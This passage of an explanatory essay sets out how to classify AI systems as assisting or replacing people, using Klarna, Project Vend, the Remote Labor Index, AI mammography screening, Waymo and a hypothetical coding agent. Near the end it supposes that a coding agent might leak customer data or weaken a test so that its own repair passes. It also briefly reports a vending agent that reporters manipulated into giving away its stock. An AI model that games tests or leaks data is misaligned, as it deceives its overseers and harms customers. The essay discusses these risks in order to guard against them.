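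If an error cost $75, each request would cost the support company $9.75 with people alone, $9.50 with the AI alone and $5 with the handoff. Used alone, the AI would be a so-so technology, because it would remove all the human work to save 25 cents a request, or less than 3 per cent. The handoff would save $4.75 and keep people answering a fifth of the requests. The software is the same either way, so whether a technology is so-so depends partly on how a company uses it. The handoff still removes most of the human work, and its larger saving helps the displaced workers only if it leads to jobs they can do.

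One reply is that cheaper services attract more customers. The economist James Bessen has shown that employment in industries such as textiles grew for decades while machines took over more of the work, because demand rose faster than labour per item fell. His finding is a good reply to the claim that automation always destroys jobs, but a weak one to Acemoglu and Restrepo, because a saving of 3 per cent can't lower prices much.

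A stronger reply is that technologies improve, so a company that adopts a mediocre system may be learning how to use a better one later. It has to pay for reorganising before it sees the benefit. Customers may also gain from quick answers at night, which don't appear in the company's accounts. Both points are plausible, but neither benefit helps workers who lose their jobs in the meantime.

Evidence from companies fits only half of the argument so far. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78 per cent of firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added only 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over three years, with almost no net effect on employment. Job losses at some firms could be offset by gains at others, and the executives' estimates are rough. Still, the survey gives little sign of the widespread displacement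 that so-so technologies would cause.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna is the best-known company to have tried replacing support staff on a large scale. In its first month, Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two thirds of the total, and Klarna said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied as with human agents, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent. On those measures the assistant wasn't below human level. But the comparison would overstate its ability if customers with harder problems were more likely to ask for a person.

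The time saved per chat may overstate the work saved. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 422,000 hours, but 700 people working 160 hours a month provide only 112,000. Either human agents had been handling nearly four chats at once, or much of the 11 minutes was waiting.

Klarna's ambitions then grew. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results. He said this was meant to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. The company had stopped hiring, and he was promising to share some of the savings with the remaining staff through higher pay.

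In 2025 Klarna changed course, telling the trade publication CX Dive that customers should always be able to speak to a human, and that AI provides speed while its staff provide empathy. According to *Klarna's AI Chatbot Saved a Reported $60M*, a blog post from the support software company CoSupport AI, customers could ask for a live agent from the start, and Klarna still used a few thousand outsourced agents. The story is often told as a company replacing its staff with AI and having to hire them back, which exaggerates both the replacement and the rehiring.

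By July 2026, CX Today was describing a two-track system at Klarna, with AI handling routine requests and people handling high-stakes or delicate ones. This is a handoff, which the cost rule favours when errors are neither trivial nor very expensive. To judge whether Klarna divides the requests correctly, we would need error rates for each kind of request, which its headline figures don't include.

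### Anthropic's shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but after the first phase Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" because Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. Anthropic thought a better set-up or a better model could fix most of the failures.

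The second phase went better. Claudius got software for keeping customer records, among other changes, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Because the company kept changing the system, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the tools.

An office shop is a sensible place to let a weak agent work alone, since a bad price loses a few dollars and someone can correct it the next day. Even there, the error rate depends on the customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an AI-powered vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Tests with ordinary customers can't predict losses to people who look for weaknesses, and once one person finds a trick,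 others can copy it.

Andon Labs, which integrated that machine's hardware and software, also tests models in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which each model runs a vending business for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The company's real AI-run store in San Francisco has done worse. Slashdot describes a September 2026 visit to the store, which had no customers and was losing money fast. One shop is weak evidence about AI in general, and plenty of shops run by people fail too, but profits in a simulation are not enough to justify handing over a real business to a model.

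### Paid professional work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a joint project of Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests agents on a wider range of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

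When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The figure was still below 5 per cent in June 2026, according to *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026), which quoted a Scale AI researcher's conclusion that agents "can do augmentation, but not automation as of now". In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 21.25 per cent, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for the model the company released in November.

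Some of the early improvement came from giving the agents more resources. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or to $150 for Fable 5.

A success rate of 41.3 per cent can be high enough for a client who tries the agent first and hires a freelancer if the result is poor, though it would be far too low for a client who used everything without checking it. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the freelancer charges *F*, trying the agent first saves an average of *pF* in freelancer fees. The attempt is worthwhile if running the agent and checking its work cost less than *pF*.

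| Date | Best success rate | Most an attempt is worth on the median project ($200) | Most it is worth on a project of average price ($633) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | $5 | $16 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 |
| October 2026 | 21.25% | $43 | $134 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $83 | $261 |

The table's figures hold only if agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects. In July, an attempt that used Fable 5's full $150 budget on a median project would have cost nearly five times what the project was worth, although the testers set the limit so that most attempts wouldn't reach it. Scale Labs' measure of cost savings counts a failed project as a saving of zero, but a client who paid for a failed attempt and then hired a freelancer would have lost money.

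Clients would do better still if they could tell in advance which projects suit an agent, but how long a job takes a person is a poor guide. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the index didn't fall for projects that take people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

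The index also excludes freelance work that involves talking to clients, so it can't show whether an agent could do Klarna's customer service. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. In November, no model met the employee standard in Epoch's tests of its own office work, which supports that warning.

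Inspection is the hardest burden to reduce. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client would have had to open the 3D file to find out. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25 per cent. Even if the agent had accepted every project that met the professional standard, about two thirds of the projects it accepted would have been below that standard.

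## Three systems classified from start to finish

A classifier can put the results of all four steps into a short record, with entries specific enough for someone else to check.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Task and deployment | What the system does, its version and tools, and who uses the output |
| Human reference | The people in the comparison, their tools and working conditions, and the year of the measurement |
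| Performance | Scores for the system and the people on the same measure, with the margin of error |
| Serious errors | How often the most harmful mistakes happen |
| Autonomy | What the system may do without a person, and what it does in practice |
| Role | Whether it assists people, replaces them, or does each in some cases |
| What would change the record | Evidence that would lead to a different answer |

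If nobody has measured something, the entry should stay blank, because later readers could mistake a guess for a result.

### AI-supported breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*:

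1. A commercial program, Transpara, gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the mammograms that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas, but the radiologists turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading.
4. The radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

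Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The record below combines the two papers.

| Entry | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|
| Task and deployment | Transpara 1.7.0 scores and marks mammograms for radiologists at four Swedish sites |
| Human reference | Two radiologists per mammogram, without AI, in 2021–22 |
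| Performance | Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers (95% confidence interval 76.4 to 84.2), against 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer |
| Serious errors | 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, against 1.76 |
| Autonomy | The program determines whether a second radiologist reads the mammogram, but can't recall or clear anyone |
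| Role | Assists each radiologist and replaces most second readings |
| What would change the record | Results for the program alone, or for one radiologist without AI |

The role entry has two parts because the program did different things for different women. About 7 per cent of mammograms scored 10 and still had two readers, so for those women the program only assisted. For about 92 per cent, it assisted one radiologist and replaced the other. The program failed to score the rest, which had standard readings. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

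The remaining radiologists still used their own judgement. They were instructed to recall women whose risk scores were in the highest 1 per cent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39 per cent of these women.

The performance entry describes radiologists working with Transpara. The trial didn't test the program alone, so it can't show whether the program is above or below the level of a radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system, tested alone on 115,973 British mammograms, found 54.1 per cent of cancers, against 43.7 per cent for the first radiologist, with slightly more false alarms. Both percentages are probably low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after the scan. The result is encouraging for AI screening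 in general, but it doesn't show how well Transpara performs alone.

The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent is also hard to interpret. Each figure is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared between screenings, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so many of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have appeared in that time. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and some of the difference could be chance. Hernström and colleagues found 58 more invasive tumours of 20 millimetres or less and no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were harmless.

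Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by 12 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure. It succeeded, but it did not establish that AI prevents these cancers. Not every one of these cancers results from a reading error. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20 to 30 per cent of them on the earlier mammogram.

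### A driverless taxi service

Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Two recent studies compare them with human drivers. Waymo publishes one, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The other, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and covers about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

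| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

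Both comparisons had to account for differences in how people and companies report crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that people don't report about half of their crashes, while driverless car companies once had to report incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage. Waymo starts with police records for the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. For injury crashes, it adjusts for the estimated 32 per cent that people don't report. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues read 736 crash reports from several driverless car companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted only 22 per cent of the crashes, even with doubtful cases included.

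These choices greatly affect the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets its taxis use, while the other averages the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do much better than people on either benchmark, but the size of their lead is less certain than a single percentage suggests. When Teoh and colleagues count all reportable crashes, the lead in San Francisco is only 35 per cent. In Austin, they found a rate 3 per cent above the human one, based on two Waymo crashes.

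Both references include people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Including them makes sense for estimating how the taxis affect road safety today, but a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo would like to make that comparison too, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. The closest comparison comes from an insurance study, which found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent car models.

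Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' driverless sample. But empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much as injuries.

| Entry | Waymo's taxis |
|---|---|
| Task and deployment | Driving on ordinary streets in five US areas, with results from many software versions combined |
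| Human reference | All drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones |
| Performance | 82% fewer injury crashes per mile on Waymo's figures; 68% fewer reportable crashes (95% confidence interval 60 to 75) on Teoh and colleagues' |
| Serious errors | About 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58; at least 19 illegal passes of school buses |
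| Autonomy | May drive without supervision in its service area; asks remote staff for advice at an undisclosed rate |
| Role | Replaces the driver on trips that a person would otherwise drive |
| What would change the record | Enough miles to measure deaths, results for freeways, and data on remote help |

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

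The school bus incidents show why serious errors need their own entry. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 after Texas officials reported that the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) reports more illegal passes in January. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate. Human drivers make this mistake too, but the record has no human rate for comparison.

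In one of those incidents, a Waymo car stopped and asked a remote agent whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed that bus. The mistake was partly a person's, but it belongs in the service's record because the service includes both the car and the people who advise it.

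These agents advise the cars but don't drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice. They also have duties after a crash. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo car hit a student, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Only a special response team in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

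How often the cars need this help is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose this. But Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That staffing level provides 11,760 hours of work a week, so the average ride could use at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. This is far less than a driver's work, though even a few seconds of advice can matter a great deal.

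Waymo's cars are at SAE Level 4, which means they need no human driver under certain conditions. The level would stay the same if they crashed ten times as often. Cruise's cars were also at Level 4. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't compare the two companies' crash rates, and the SAE level doesn't show which rate was lower.

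### A coding agent that works overnight

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 100 repairs to its billing software. Each would take an experienced engineer about six hours. The agent works through the night on a separate copy of the code, and in the morning an engineer decides which changes to release. The company also has two groups of engineers attempt the same repairs without AI, with these results:

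| Who does the repairs | Pass the automatic tests | Good enough to release unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| New engineers | 60 | 55 |
| The agent | 75 | 40 |
| Engineers with years of experience on this code | 90 | 85 |

The agent is below expert level on both measures. It is above novice level on the tests but below it on finished work. This could happen if the agent wrote code that handled every tested case but was hard to maintain. METR and Epoch AI found similar gaps between automatic scores and usable work.

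Whether the agent needs help also depends on how the company judges its repairs. The agent can meet the standard alone if 70 out of 100 repairs must pass the tests, but it needs an engineer's corrections if 70 must be good enough to release unchanged.

The system's role depends on what the engineer does in the morning. Suppose that the 100 changes contain five serious faults, four of them in the 30 changes that affect payments, and that a careful reading catches 60 per cent of faults.

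| What the engineer does | Role of the agent | Serious faults released, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and corrects all 100 changes | Assists | 2 |
| Reads the 30 payment changes and releases the rest unread | Handoff | 2.6 |
| Releases everything unread | Replaces | 5 |

Reading fewer than a third of the changes prevents most of the faults that a full review would prevent. For the handoff, the record would be as follows:

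| Entry | The coding agent |
|---|---|
| Task and deployment | Repairs billing software overnight on a separate copy of the code |
| Human reference | New and experienced engineers at the same company, without AI |
| Performance | 75% pass the tests (95% confidence interval 66 to 82); 40% are good enough to release unchanged (31 to 50) |
| Serious errors | 5 per 100 changes before review, about 2.6 after it |
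| Autonomy | May work alone all night but not release anything; in practice, an engineer releases 70 of the 100 changes unread |
| Role | Assists with 30 changes and replaces an engineer on 70 |
| What would change the record | A different reference or pass mark, or logs showing that the engineer reads more or fewer changes |

At the end, the engineer reviews the code the agent wrote, but she may not see everything it did along the way. It might have sent customer data to an outside service or weakened a test so that its own repair would pass. Rejecting the repair in the morning wouldn't undo a data leak. The separate copy of the code therefore matters as much as her review, provided that the agent can't reach live data or outside services from it. Someone also needs to check the agent's log of actions.

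If the agent misunderstands a task at the start, it can waste a night's work before anyone reviews it. A question after ten minutes could prevent this, but nobody is there to answer it. Neither the length of the run nor METR's time horizon measures how well the agent handles misunderstandings, since a long run may mean steady progress or hours spent on the wrong problem.

### When to fill in the record again

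A new version of the system needs a new record, even if the product keeps its name. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography program. The older one gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. If a clinic sent only top-scoring mammograms to two radiologists, as the Swedish trial did, the upgrade would cut the share of these cancers that only one radiologist read from 12.9 to 6.5 per cent. The newer version did no better on cancers that appeared between screenings, so a single figure for the upgrade would be misleading.

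New tools can change a system's classification even when the model stays the same. If the coding agent gets access to the live billing database, its test scores may not change, but a mistake could now delete customers' records before anyone reviews the agent's work. The company would have to update the entries for serious errors and autonomy.

A change in the mix of cases can also make old scores unreliable. When researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold needed recalibrating. Waymo's crash figures cover ordinary streets, so a freeway service would need its own crash figures.

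Reviewers may also stop checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the lead in cancer detection in the Swedish trial was about 20 per cent among the first 80,000 women. It was 29 per cent in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become used to the program and trusted it more. More trust helps while the program is right, but it can lead radiologists to accept its mistakes. A clinic could track how often radiologists recall women with the highest risk scores. If that share rose from 39 per cent towards 100 but the radiologists found no more cancers, they would probably have stopped judging the images for themselves.

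The human reference can change even when the system doesn't. In 2024, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes in San Francisco was 31 per cent below the human rate for that year. The same Waymo rate was 48 per cent below the human rate for 2023, when human drivers had more reported crashes.

AI use can raise or lower the human reference. If new engineers start using AI and pass 80 of the 100 tests instead of 60, the coding agent, which passes 75, falls from above novice level to below it. If experienced engineers stop writing code by hand and, when tested without AI, pass only 70 tests instead of 90, the agent rises above expert level although it hasn't improved.

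To decide whether to replace people, the company should compare the agent with engineers as they work now, including their AI tools. To track the agent's progress, it should keep the original scores. If the agent's rating rises because engineers have lost practice, that is a poor reason to give it more autonomy, since those engineers will probably also catch fewer of its faults.

Screening programmes could face the same problem. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800 if her workload fell by 44 per cent. A programme could find out whether that is enough practice by having radiologists read some old cases without AI every year.

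### Where two careful classifiers could disagree

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about AI-supported breast screening. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the Swedish trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still reads each mammogram. Fredrik Strand, senior author on another Swedish study, cited the trial's early results when he told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". In his study, AI with one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists.

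The first entry in the record, the task, would show why Gommers and Strand differ. If the task is "screening a woman for breast cancer", the program assists, because a radiologist always makes the decision. If the task is "the second reading of a mammogram that scores 9 or below", the program replaces a person. Gommers and Strand can both be right, because Gommers was talking about professionals and Strand about readings.

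Two people classifying the program could agree on the task but still disagree about whether the program did the second radiologist's work or only identified women who didn't need a second reading. The evidence listed in the last entry, a group of women whose mammograms one radiologist reads without AI, would help, but the trial had no such group. If that radiologist found as many cancers as two normally do, the second reading would have been unnecessary, and the program would have replaced very little. If she found fewer, the program was probably doing some of the second radiologist's work.
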